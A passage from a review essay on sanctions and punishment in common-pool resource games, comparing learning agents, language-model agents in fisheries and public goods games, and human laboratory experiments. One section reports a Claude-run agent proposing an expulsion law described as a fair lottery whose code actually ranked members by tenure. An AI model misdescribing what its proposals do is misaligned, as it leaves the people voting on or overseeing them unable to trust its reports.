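Each of the two had only two possible targets, so random attacks would have hit Pedro 50% of the time. They attacked him about six times as often as they attacked each other. This was much more selective than anything in the run with bots, and it shows that these models would use a beam against a particular agent when they had a reason to.

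But the experimenters gave the agents the reason to attack. The agents didn't have to find out who was over-harvesting, because they had been given its name and a warning about it. The prompts also encouraged them to act on the warning. Before every action, an agent had to list the biggest threats to its own welfare, and its plans were supposed to maximise its long-term wellbeing. Attacking the agent described as a risk is a natural response to those instructions.

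Pedro's conduct might also have played a part, but the experiment can't show how much. The researchers didn't try a false label, so the agent labelled as bad was always the one with selfish instructions. In the earlier runs, those instructions had hardly changed how often agents went for last apples. If Pedro also behaved much like the others, most of the effect came from the label.

Another possibility is that the other two were retaliating against Pedro, since an agent that gets hit receives a message naming its attacker. A record of who attacked first in each run would help rule this out.

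Mosquera and colleagues say that the attacks on Pedro benefited the orchard's sustainability, but they report neither harvests nor remaining apples for this experiment. The only indirect evidence in the appendices is the running time, since runs stop early when the apples are gone. The Pedro runs took 152 minutes on average, compared with 151 for the earlier runs without personalities, which doesn't suggest that the orchard lasted longer. This is weak evidence, though, because running time also depends on the speed of the models, and both sets of runs may have reached the round limit.

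### Recognising an over-harvester

To punish over-harvesters that aren't labelled, an agent has to see who takes an apple, judge whether taking it harmed the shared supply, and recognise that harvester later. The 2017 agents could not do any of this reliably because they had no memory and their rivals all looked alike. Later designers identified offenders for the agents, for example by giving offenders a visible mark.

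The agents in *Melting Pot 2.0* have a memory, but they see only nine squares ahead, five to each side and one behind. If a bot strips a patch outside that area, they later find only bare ground.

Even an agent that sees everything may have trouble telling greedy agents from restrained ones, because they do mostly the same things. Both eat from full trees, and they differ only in how they treat the last few apples. Suppose greedy agents take nine out of ten last apples they come across and restrained agents take one out of ten. In a game with five tested agents and two bots, each tested agent faces four restrained players and two greedy ones, so it should start with a one-third chance that a given player is greedy. After seeing that player take a last apple, it should raise the chance to 82%. But if restrained agents take half of the last apples they find, the same observation raises the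 chance to only 47%, and an immediate attack would be slightly more likely to hit a restrained agent than a greedy one.

Over-harvesters are therefore hardest to identify when the rest of the population isn't very restrained either. This limits what the Melting Pot tests can show about self-interested agents. These agents over-harvest too, so the bots hardly stand out, and hitting the bots instead of one another would make little difference to the orchard.

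The language-model agents had far better information than any of the learners. The game descriptions they received named the agent that took an apple, gave its position, labelled each tree, and gave the number of apples remaining in view. An agent that saw a last apple disappear could in principle have worked out who took it. Mosquera and colleagues think the agents should have concluded from the bots' harvesting that they needed to attack the bots, but the agents showed little sign of doing so. They were willing to attack Pedro once someone had told them about him. These models seem to have found it harder to identify an offender than to act on an accusation, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

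The same descriptions would have made deterrence difficult, even with longer time-outs. An agent that got hit learned who had attacked it but not why. A bystander read only that someone had been attacked at a certain position. Unless the agents connected these reports with earlier harvesting, they could not know that taking a last apple made a hit more likely.

A better test would vary the label and the conduct separately. The researchers could plant one greedy agent and one restrained agent, then tell the others that the restrained one was selfish. Agents that judged by conduct would still attack the greedy one, while agents that believed the label would waste their time attacking the restrained one as the greedy one kept taking apples. A version with no label would show whether agents can find the over-harvester by themselves, and the number of apples left at the end would show whether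 finding it helped.

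## Language-model agents with fines, votes and weapons

Mosquera and colleagues told their agents that Pedro was selfish before the agents attacked him. Other researchers let language-model agents decide for themselves whom to fine, which rules to adopt and whether to expel a member. These agents read a description of the situation and name a target. They don't have to chase or aim, so if over-harvesters go unpunished, poor aim can't be the reason.

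Several of these experiments build on GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Language-model agents share a fishery, choose how much to catch each round, and talk between rounds. According to *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, the agents cooperated better when their instructions spelled out what would happen if everyone caught more than a certain amount. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that agents in GovSim could not spend their own resources to punish others.

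Two of the experiments that added sanctions use a renewable fishery, and two use a public goods game, where agents contribute to a common pot. Punishment can't relieve pressure on a stock in the public goods game because there isn't one, so it can raise contributions only by changing agents' behaviour.

| Experiment | What the agents share | Agents per group | Loss to the punisher | Loss to the target |
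|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Common pot, no stock | 7 | 1 token | 3 tokens |
| *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* | Common pot, no stock | 4 | 1 token | 3 tokens |
| *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* | Renewable fishery | 10 | None, according to the parameter list | 10 units of wealth |
| Rehm | Renewable fishery | 5 | None, but a majority has to agree | Catch above a limit, or membership |

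### Choosing a group with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chooses between a group whose members can sanction each other and one without sanctions. It then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot. The game multiplies each pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. Each agent has another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group can spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gives the target one token as a reward or takes away three as a punishment. Agents get new identification numbers every round, so they can see who contributed little in the current round but can't track anyone across rounds.

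If all seven agents join the same group, each gets back only about 0.23 tokens for every token it contributes. An agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens therefore ends up about 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them. If each of the other six members spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18 tokens, more than it gained by free riding.

| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round | Estimated loss to punishment |
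|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
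| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The estimated loss in the last column is the average payoff agents would have earned without punishment, minus what they actually earned. Without punishment, an agent would average 40 tokens a round plus 0.6 for every token contributed. Rewards don't change this average because they only move a token from one agent to another, but each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target.

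The first four models in the table are ordinary language models, and the rest are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the models worse at cooperating. Contributions by o1-mini agents eventually fell to zero. One of these agents wrote that the group it had joined had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

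Agents running the four ordinary models never free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. They also rewarded far more than they punished, while people in the experiment that this game copies gave 1.66 punishments per reward. But these agents gave one another little to punish, so their low ratios of punishments to rewards don't show that they would tolerate a free rider.

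The ratios also don't show how often agents punished each other. A loss of 4.4 tokens means each Llama agent gave out about 1.1 punishments a round. At 0.06 punishments per reward, it must also have given out about 18 rewards. These agents apparently spent almost their whole budget each round, mostly on rewarding one another.

In some groups, agents lost most or all of their gains from contributing to punishment. GPT-4o-mini agents gained about 8.9 tokens each per round by contributing and lost 7.5 to punishment. With o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, agents gained 7.5 and lost 10.6, so they would have done better if nobody had contributed or punished. That result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the other models had five runs each.

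The experiment doesn't show whether the threat of punishment raised contributions, because all agents had the option of joining the sanctioning group. Joining clearly wasn't enough to ensure high contributions, since agents running o3-mini at the medium setting always chose that group yet contributed only about half their tokens. GPT-4o agents contributed more and hardly punished, although the possibility of punishment may still have influenced them. The researchers ran these tests in early 2025, so all the models are now well out of date.

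### Punishment that didn't raise contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June 2026, compares games with and without punishment. All agents run Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four play ten rounds. Each agent has 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the pot returns 0.4 to each member. In the version with punishment, agents see what the others contributed and can then assign each of them up to 10 punishment points.

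Adding punishment slightly lowered contributions. In the last round, agents with punishment contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less than agents without it, depending on model size. People in the original experiment contributed about 12 tokens more with punishment.

This drop is small compared with the effect of wording. The prompts used four different names for the same sanction. Agents running the 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens in the last round when the prompt called the sanction "punishment" but 5.9 when the prompt called it "points". Adding the sanction had lowered the same model's contributions by 2.2 tokens, so the experiment can't establish that punishment itself discouraged contributing.

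The agents often punished the wrong members. With three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. At 1.5 billion parameters, agents received about 0.6 more units of punishment for each extra token they contributed. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, but the pattern was unstable. At 7 billion parameters, agents punished low contributors more in the first round and high contributors more over the whole game.

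In people, antisocial punishment can be revenge by free riders against those who punished them. The Qwen agents showed almost no sign of this. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. In some cases the agents punished high contributors in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge.

However, the agents may not have known that they had been punished. The prompt that asks for a contribution, printed in the paper's appendix, doesn't mention punishment. It lists everyone's contributions in earlier rounds and a single figure for the agent's own earnings. If agents in the version with punishment read the same prompt, they could have noticed a fine only as unexplained low earnings, and only if that figure included fines. They would have had no reason to expect punishment for contributing little.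 That would make the experiment a poor test of deterrence, and it may also explain why punished agents didn't take revenge.

The program that read the agents' replies also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it couldn't understand a reply. The paper argues that this hardly affects the results on targeting and revenge. But if these failures were random, the added zeros would pull both measures towards zero.

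### Fines and a shared rule in a fishery

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, ten agents share a lake that holds up to 300 fish, which they can deplete. An agent's catch is proportional to its effort and to the remaining stock. Each agent eats a fixed amount every round and starves if its wealth falls below zero.

The researchers first tested the design with agents that follow simple rules. Each round, an agent picks another at random and sometimes inspects its catch. If the catch is above the group's limit, the inspector may fine the other agent 10 units. Agents also tend to copy the strategies of wealthier agents. A fine makes an agent poorer, so others are less likely to copy it. Over time, this makes over-harvesting rarer, even though fined agents don't decide to behave better.

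In one test, the researchers switched off fines after 15 rounds. Cooperation then collapsed sooner, and the agents depleted the lake faster. The original apple game had no test that took punishment away after agents had experienced it. But fines can also starve an agent, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of deterrence from the effect of having fewer harvesters.

At moderate growth rates, heavier fines generally helped groups survive longer. The researchers counted a group as collapsed as soon as one member starved, so a group couldn't improve its score by fining an over-harvester until it starved. The longer survival must therefore have come mainly from changes in how much agents harvested.

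Two inconsistencies in the paper weaken these tests. It describes punishment as costly to the punisher, but its parameter list sets the cost at zero. If the list is right, agents had nothing to gain by leaving punishment to others, so second-order free riding could not arise. The text also describes altruistic agents as harvesting less and punishing more than selfish ones, but in the parameter list altruistic agents punish violators at most 10% of the time and selfish agents 40% to 50% of the time. It is therefore unclear what comparing altruistic and selfish groups shows about punishment.

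#### Language models in the same lake

The language-model agents play villagers who see everyone's effort and total wealth. Each round, a villager chooses its effort and can name one other villager to fine, judging for itself whether that villager has broken the community's policy. The villagers then propose new policies in words and vote on them. Some groups start with altruistic principles, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with selfish ones, such as catching as much as possible while fish are abundant.

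Each run lasted at most 50 rounds. When fish reproduced quickly, groups running DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50, while groups running GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30. When fish reproduced slowly, groups running smaller models collapsed early, whatever their starting principles.

The researchers then removed voting, information about other agents' success, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups with only the information lasted 17.6, and groups with only voting lasted 27.1. Agents could apparently still fine each other in every version, so the option to fine wasn't enough to sustain groups that had no common policy.

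One explanation is that fines need a shared rule, because agents otherwise disagree about what counts as an offence. But the policy could also work without fines, since villagers read it before choosing their effort. The paper doesn't report how often language-model agents fined each other or whom they chose, and they could issue fines in every version. Only one of the 12 example policies it prints mentions penalties, and DeepSeek-R1 proposed that one at round 50, when the run was ending.

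### Laws that agents write themselves

The agents in Rehm's fishery have more control over sanctions because they write the laws themselves. Five agents try to last 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish per round. A law can expel members, limit catches, transfer fish from one agent's savings to another agent, or manage a common treasury. A checker tests each proposal on a copy of the fishery, and voters see a one-sentence summary and a preview of the immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round, so no agent has to give up anything to enforce it.

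Eight models from four companies each played five runs in every setting. In the easiest setting, the lake can sustain a catch of 50 fish a round, above the 35 that the group needs. In the other two, the lake's capacity shrinks over the first few rounds until it can sustain only 32.5 fish a round in one and 28 in the other.

| Sustainable catch once capacity settles | Success without laws | Success with laws |
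|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

A run counts as a success if the group reaches round 12 and nobody starves, even if most of its members have been expelled.

With plenty of fish, laws raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, from 21 of 40 runs to 30. The difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.211). The effect also depended on the model. Groups running Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, while those running Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one.

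#### How many of the laws were sanctions

Across the three settings, the agents proposed 2,171 valid laws and passed 531.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed | Share of all laws passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% | 67.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% | 28.2% |
| Expulsion, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Expulsion that might happen later | 4.5% | 7.1% | 1.3% |
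| Other | 2.5% | 18.5% | 1.9% |

Expulsions made up about 21% of proposals but only 2.4% of the laws that passed. The agents therefore adopted hardly any sanctions, if only expulsion counts as one.

But catch limits carry a sanction too. By default, an agent that catches more than its limit loses the whole excess. Laws can lower this penalty but can't raise it above 100% of the excess. In the deterrence condition, p is 1 and L is at most g, so an agent loses nothing by breaking its limit, and under the default penalty it gains nothing either. A fine that only cancelled the gain was too weak for the learning agents of Zosh and colleagues. Such a fine may work better on language-model agents, because they can read the rule instead of learning it by trial and error. Rehm doesn't report how often agents broke their limits or how many laws changed the penalty.

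At most about 1% of individual catches exceeded what the whole group could sustainably take. The groups mostly failed because five moderate catches added up to too much, and punishing greedy individuals doesn't solve that problem.

### Why expulsion came too late

In the harshest setting, the lake can feed only four of the five agents, and each round of delay in expelling one reduces the number it can feed. If a group with a full lake of 56 fish expels one agent immediately, the lake keeps refilling. If all five fish for one more round first, they leave 21 fish, which double to 42. The lake can then sustain a catch of only 21, enough for three agents. After another round with five agents, the lake holds only 14 fish and can feed one.

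Rehm's runs fit this arithmetic. With catches this limited, all seven groups that first expelled someone in the opening rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that first did so halfway through or later. The samples are small, and the groups that acted early may have been better run in other ways.

Agents often proposed expulsions in this setting but almost never passed them. Voters saw 118 proposals whose previews named the members who would be expelled, and only two passed. Of the 118, 91 would have expelled two or more members at once. Agents who would have been expelled voted in favour 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed did so 18% of the time.

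One of the two produced the setting's only success. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a law for emergencies, when the lake held fewer than 28 fish. The number of members to keep was the stock minus 14, divided by seven and rounded down, with a minimum of one. For any stock below 28 this gives one, so the law expelled four of the five agents, including its author. It passed by three votes to two. All three votes in favour came from agents it expelled, so the agent it kept must have voted against it.

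The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked members by how long they had been in the game. All five had presumably been there from the start, so they would have tied and the law would have kept the first agent on the list. Nothing in the code depended on how much anyone had caught.

#### Other ways to survive

Rehm tried three changes in the same setting. One of them, letting the models reason at length before acting, raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. The agents then passed 30% of the expulsions they proposed, and all 11 successful groups had expelled someone. Reasoning models did poorly in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, perhaps because the games differ. In the public goods game, a self-interested agent does best by free riding, but in the fishery every agent starves if the group does nothing.

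Starting the treasury with 100 fish also raised the success rate to 27.5%, but for a different reason. The lake falls seven fish short of the group's needs each round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so the treasury could cover the shortfall if the agents passed a law to distribute its fish. Ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

In the third version, one agent could enact laws without a vote. It enacted all 32 proposed expulsions, but only 15% of groups succeeded. These groups passed far fewer laws of every kind than groups with extended reasoning, which may be why removing the vote didn't help more.

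### Threats pass more easily than expulsions

Agents were more willing to approve an expulsion that might happen later than one that would happen at once. To find out why, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and changed when it would take effect. The eight models then voted on the versions outside the game, casting 2,382 usable ballots. They approved the law 8.3% of the time when the preview named the victim, but 54.7% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no victim.

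The voters mostly understood what they were approving. They mentioned in their own words that the law would remove someone in two thirds of their explanations for votes on the delayed version. Showing them the full code lowered approval of both versions but left a large gap between them. When Rehm added a sentence naming the future victim, approval of the delayed version fell to 32.6%. Most of this drop came from agents who learned that they would be the victim.

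This matters for deterrence because a law against over-harvesting would normally resemble the delayed version. If a law expels anyone who catches more than ten fish and nobody has done so yet, its preview shows nobody being expelled. Agents should therefore find it easier to pass such a law than to expel a particular member, and the computer would enforce it without another vote. Rehm's experiment suggests that such laws could pass, but it doesn't test whether they would make agents catch less. Across all versions of the game, agents passed 66 laws that might expel someone later, but the group went on to lose a member to expulsion in only 24 of those cases.

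### Offenders or extra mouths

The expulsions in Rehm's fishery mostly look like a response to scarcity. When a stocked treasury gave agents other food, expulsions fell from 23% of proposals to 6%, although greedy agents became no less greedy. Of the 701 proposed laws that could expel members, 98% used a general rule to choose whom to expel and named nobody in the code. Such a rule could pick the member with the largest catch, since laws can read every agent's latest and total catch, but Rehm doesn't report how many did.

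Rehm also ran a separate set of 5,760 ballots on a law that expels one named agent, without telling the voters how that agent had behaved. Approval in the main set of votes was 50 points higher when the lake couldn't feed everyone than when fish were plentiful. The voters had no evidence of over-harvesting, so they can't have been punishing it.

When a note on the ballot said that the rules allowed expulsion only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, approval for expelling another agent fell by 28 points, with a drop in all eight models. A note that the expelled agent wouldn't survive lowered approval by only 10 points. The models evidently considered misconduct when the rules required it, but many were otherwise willing to expel an agent who had done nothing wrong.

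A single sentence could also change whom agents were willing to sacrifice. When there were too few fish for everyone, agents approved their own expulsion 91% of the time with a note about duty to the community, 2.5% with a note about self-interest, and 34% with no note. None of these rates is therefore a fixed property of the models.

An armed agent can respond to scarcity without persuading others. Masumori and Ikegami's GPT-4o agents attacked in more than 80% of trials, but they had nothing to harvest, so there was no over-harvesting to punish. Each agent also had only one possible target, so the experiment can't show which target an agent would choose from a group. That choice would help distinguish the two motives, because an agent attacking for energy should prefer a neighbour with plenty of it, even one that had harvested with restraint, while an agent punishing over-harvesting should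 prefer the greedy neighbour, even if it had little left to take.

Voting makes this kind of attack harder. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, Rehm's groups passed only 3.4% of proposed expulsions by majority vote, while agents who could decide alone enacted every one. Agents with weapons are more like the latter, because they need nobody's consent. Voting protected individual members from the others, but here it also blocked expulsions that could have kept the rest of the group alive.

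## Laboratory experiments with people

Experiments with people usually compare the same game with and without fines, and they pay participants according to how much they harvest. Few of the experiments with language-model agents made that comparison. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested agreements alone, fines alone and the two together. The results show that fines can raise a group's harvest and still leave the group poorer.

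### What fines gain and what they destroy

*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes the game, in which eight people each receive either 10 or 25 tokens a round. They can invest tokens in a common pool or in an alternative that pays a fixed amount per token. The pool pays well at first, but every extra token lowers the return on all the others. The pool resets each round, so over-harvesting wastes money without depleting a stock.

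The group does best with 36 tokens in the pool. The pool's return follows a quadratic curve, so if the group invests X tokens, it earns this share of the most it could gain over the alternative:

X(72 − X) / 36²

Self-interested players should each invest eight tokens, 64 in total, which earns them about 39% of the maximum. With 72 tokens in the pool, that share falls to zero, and beyond 72 the group would do better to invest nothing in it.

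Suppose all eight agree to invest 4.5 tokens each and seven keep the agreement. The eighth can earn about 2.5 times as much from the pool by investing 20 tokens, or 1.9 times as much by investing 10 if that is all they have. The damage to the group differs even more, since a defector who invests 20 tokens reduces the group's yield to about 81% of the maximum, while one who invests 10 leaves it at 98%.

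When participants could neither talk nor impose fines, groups with 10 tokens per person reached 34% of the maximum, and groups with 25 tokens per person reached 21%. Individuals rarely invested the predicted eight tokens. Ostrom (1998) reports in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* that some followed a rule of thumb, investing more if the pool had just paid better than the alternative and less if it had paid worse. Investment rose until returns collapsed, then fell, then rose again. Peter Deadman later programmed artificial agents with similar rules and got the same cycles.

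The experiments with fines all used 25 tokens. Participants could see how much each anonymous player had invested. After ten rounds, they could also pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Participants often paid, although a purely selfish player never would. They fined more when the fee was low and when the fine was large compared with the fee.

In the table, gross yield is the group's share of the maximum before subtracting fees and fines, and net yield is what remains afterwards.

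| Rules | Gross yield | Net yield |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, no fines | 55% | 55% |
| A discussion before every round, no fines | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, then fines imposed by the experimenter | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, then fines chosen by vote | 93% | 90% |

Fines alone raised the gross yield by 16 percentage points, but the fees and fines used up 28 points, so participants took home less than they would have without fines. Measuring only investment would have missed this loss and made the fines look effective.

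The size of this loss is uncertain because the 1998 paper gives a baseline of −3% instead of 21%. A net yield of 9% would be a small improvement on that, but Ostrom also concludes in that paper that fees and fines wiped out the gain.

Players in this game cannot remove anyone from the pool, so the higher gross yield must come from changes in how much people invested. Most fines went to heavy investors, as deterrence requires, but some went to people who had invested little. These were apparently "blind revenge" by players who had been fined and guessed who had fined them.

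#### Why talking helped so much

Groups that talked before every round had a higher net yield than groups that talked once and then faced imposed fines. With 10 tokens per person, groups that talked before every round reached 99% of the maximum, and participants broke their agreements only 5% of the time. Standard game theory, by contrast, treats promises that nobody can enforce as worthless.

Discussion let people make promises and scold those who broke them, as well as learn which strategy was best. In an experiment by Moir that Ostrom describes, the experimenter just announced the best joint strategy, and this changed investment for only one round. Participants in discussions couldn't see who had broken an agreement, but complaining to the whole group, a kind of punishment that reduces nobody's earnings, was often enough to bring defectors back to the agreement.

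The groups that voted for fines did best. They agreed on how much to invest and set fines between 10 cents and a dollar. Participants broke the agreement only 4% of the time, so fees and fines took up just 3 percentage points of yield. This fits successful deterrence, in which everyone knows the penalty and people rarely have to impose it.

But the fines may not fully explain the results. Only four of the six groups with this choice agreed on a plan and on fines. The other two reached 56% of the maximum, and their participants defected 42% of the time. Because the groups chose for themselves, those that voted for fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. All the participants had also played earlier versions of the game.

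### Harvesting in real time

Janssen and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, ran the human experiment most similar to the apple game. Five people move around a 29-by-29 grid with the arrow keys and press the space bar to collect tokens worth two cents each. Each period lasts four minutes, and how fast tokens grow back depends on how many are left.

The grid starts with 210 tokens. A group that collects them as fast as it can gets only a few more than that before none are left. A patient group can collect about 665 by letting tokens spread until they fill half the squares, holding them at that level, and taking everything just before time runs out.

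In some periods, people could punish another player by paying one token to take two away from them. They could do this at any time, as long as they had tokens to spend and there were still tokens on the grid. In other periods, they could exchange text messages beforehand. Each group played three periods with punishment, messages or both, and three periods with neither. Some groups played the periods with neither option first, and others played them last. The experiment involved 165 people in 33 groups.

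Groups that started with neither option emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the second and third periods. Groups that could talk often agreed to leave the tokens alone for a set time. Janssen and colleagues estimate that talking added about 92 tokens to a group's gross harvest per period, compared with a baseline of about 298. Groups that had talked for three periods kept up their harvests after they could no longer talk.

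Fines added about 4 tokens by the same estimate, with a standard error of 22, so they had no detectable effect. When groups got fines after three periods with neither option, their gross harvest fell. Fines may not explain all of that drop, because groups with neither option were already emptying the grid faster each period. No group played all six periods with neither option, so it's unclear how much harvests would have fallen anyway.

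#### Why the fines didn't work

In half of the periods that allowed fines, nobody used them. Groups that couldn't talk imposed about three per period on average. Each fine destroyed three tokens, one from the punisher and two from the target, so fines used up about nine tokens per period, or 3% of the harvest. These losses were small, unlike those in the common-pool game, where people lost too much to fees and fines. But the fines didn't improve harvesting.

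The deterrence condition suggests one reason. There were three fines for roughly 300 tokens taken, or about one per 100. Each fine was two tokens, so the expected penalty was only about 0.02 tokens per token taken, which gave anyone who cared only about money almost no reason to slow down.

But the size of the fine can't be the whole explanation. People who were fined slowed their harvesting afterwards when their group could talk, but with the same fine they behaved like everyone else when it couldn't. This is close to the comparison between hit and unhit agents that is still missing for the apple game.

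Janssen and colleagues argue that when people can't talk, someone who is fined can't tell whether the objection is to how much they took, where they harvested or how fast they moved. In groups that could talk, people mostly fined others for breaking an agreement, so those fined knew what to change.

In groups that couldn't talk, people said they fined others for going too fast or having too many tokens, and the record of fines supports this. So aiming fines at over-harvesters wasn't enough to make punishment help. However, people may also have fined those with too many tokens out of envy, as the envious agents of Hughes and colleagues did.

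Retaliation made fining less attractive. People who were fined retaliated 13% of the time when groups couldn't talk, compared with 9% when they could. In a survey afterwards, people in groups that couldn't talk named fear of retaliation as an important reason for not fining others, while people in groups that could talk didn't mention it.

Fines may also have damaged agreements. Groups that could both talk and fine harvested less once they lost both options, while groups that had only talked kept their gains. The drop appeared only in groups that had used fines. Janssen and colleagues suspect that fining erodes cooperation, but failing cooperation could also have led to the fines, since people fine others when an agreement is already breaking down.

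These results don't contradict the recovery in the 2017 apple game, because fines don't remove anyone from play. But time-outs might not have helped much at this speed. Keeping one of the five people out at all times would have delayed depletion from 90 seconds to only about 112, ignoring regrowth.

### Dividing the field and keeping others out

People can also protect a resource by agreeing who harvests where. *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008) used a similar real-time game with three rounds. The title refers to territorial use rights in fisheries, which reserve an area of water for particular users. Anyone could harvest anywhere in every round, and groups that couldn't talk quickly stripped the field. When participants could meet face to face, they made informal rules, such as dividing the field into territories.

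Someone whose territory others respect gets all the regrowth from the tokens they leave. The armed agent in the apple game gained this advantage by shooting intruders, whereas these participants gained it by agreeing to keep out of each other's territory. Such an agreement can protect the whole field if everyone has a share.

Such an agreement depends on people's willingness to keep it, so some may prefer a formal rule. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone, Menczer and Ostrom let people invest in replacing open access with private property, and half of them did. Groups that had private property in the second round also made different decisions in the third, when the field was open again. People who learn restraint under private property may therefore keep it for a while after open access returns, although they could keep other habits too.

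De Geest, Kidwai and Portillo studied a shared resource with "insiders", who have a right to use it, and "outsiders", who can poach from it. Some insiders earned their right and others got it at random. Insiders could punish outsiders in only some versions of the game.

A fine for poaching punishes entry, regardless of how much a person takes. It can protect the stock when insiders hold back and outsiders don't. But insiders could also use it to reserve a resource for themselves and then over-harvest it. To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to measure the insiders' harvest as well as poaching.

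### Letting inspectors keep the fine

In the fining games above, punishers get no direct payment. *Decentralized management of common property resources* (Casari and Plott, 2003) tested an arrangement that villages in the Alps used for centuries. A user could pay to inspect another user, and kept the fine if the inspection revealed over-harvesting.

If an inspection costs k, the fine is F and a user has probability v of having over-harvested, inspecting that user pays when

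vF > k

Suppose an inspection costs 1 token and the fine is 5. Inspecting is then worthwhile if more than 20% of users over-harvest. If over-harvesting gains a user 2 tokens, the threat of a fine deters it once the chance of inspection exceeds 40%. Selfish users should therefore end up with about 20% over-harvesting and inspectors checking about 40% of users, because inspectors would lose tokens if violations were any rarer.

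Letting inspectors keep the fines they collect removes much of the second-order free-riding problem, as the reward for hitting marked agents does in the berry game. The group also loses less. A fine of 5 passes from one player to another, so the group loses only the 1 token spent on the inspection. In the game with the common pool, a fine of 5 with a fee of 1 would have destroyed 6 tokens.

Casari and Plott report that the arrangement made resource use considerably more efficient. A model in which people differ and some are altruistic or spiteful fitted the results better than a model of identical, selfish users. Spiteful people enjoy reducing others' earnings, so they may inspect even when fewer than 20% of users over-harvest. Spite can therefore help enforce a rule, as long as only offenders have to pay.

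People may also be imperfect at working out which choices earn them the most. *Understanding an Economic Dilemma* (Casari, 2002) simulated selfish agents that had limited memory and improved their strategies by trial and error. These agents reproduced most features of the human results without any spite or altruism. Selfish agents that are still learning can therefore appear to have a taste for punishment, so motives are as hard to infer from people's choices as from the hits in the apple game.

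Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, compared strict sanctions with graduated ones, in which the fine grows with repeated or more serious offences. Graduated sanctions worked better in the long term, which agrees with the simulations of Zosh and colleagues. Letting groups choose their own type of sanction had less consistent benefits.

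### Punishing without anything to gain

Participants who stay in the same group may punish because they expect to benefit later. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) designed a public goods game that rules out this motive. The Qwen language models later played a version of this game.

As in that version, groups of four play for ten rounds. Each person gets 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each member. Groups stay together in one condition, while in another the computer reshuffles 24 people into new groups every round, so the chance of meeting the same three people next time is below 0.05%.

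After seeing everyone's contributions, people can give each other up to ten punishment points. Each point takes away 10% of what the target earned that round. One point costs the punisher 1 token, three cost 4, and ten cost 30.

Suppose three people contribute all their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider earns 44 tokens, 12 more than by contributing. Three punishment points take away 13.2 tokens, more than the free rider gained. This punishment costs the contributors 3 tokens in total if each gives one point, but 4 if one of them gives all three.

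Selfish people would never pay to punish in the reshuffled groups, because someone else would get the benefit. Expecting no punishment, they would all contribute nothing. But people in these groups contributed 58% of their tokens on average when punishment was possible, two to four times as much as when it wasn't. Across both versions, average contributions with punishment ranged from 50% to 95%.

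The further a person's contribution fell below those of the cooperators, the more punishment the person received, so even a small increase reduced the penalty. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 follow-up, about three quarters of all punishments came from people who contributed more than average and went to people who contributed less than average.

The game has no resource stock, so punishment cannot help by relieving pressure on one, and nobody gains by punishing a stranger. The rise in contributions is therefore strong evidence that the threat of punishment can change behaviour.

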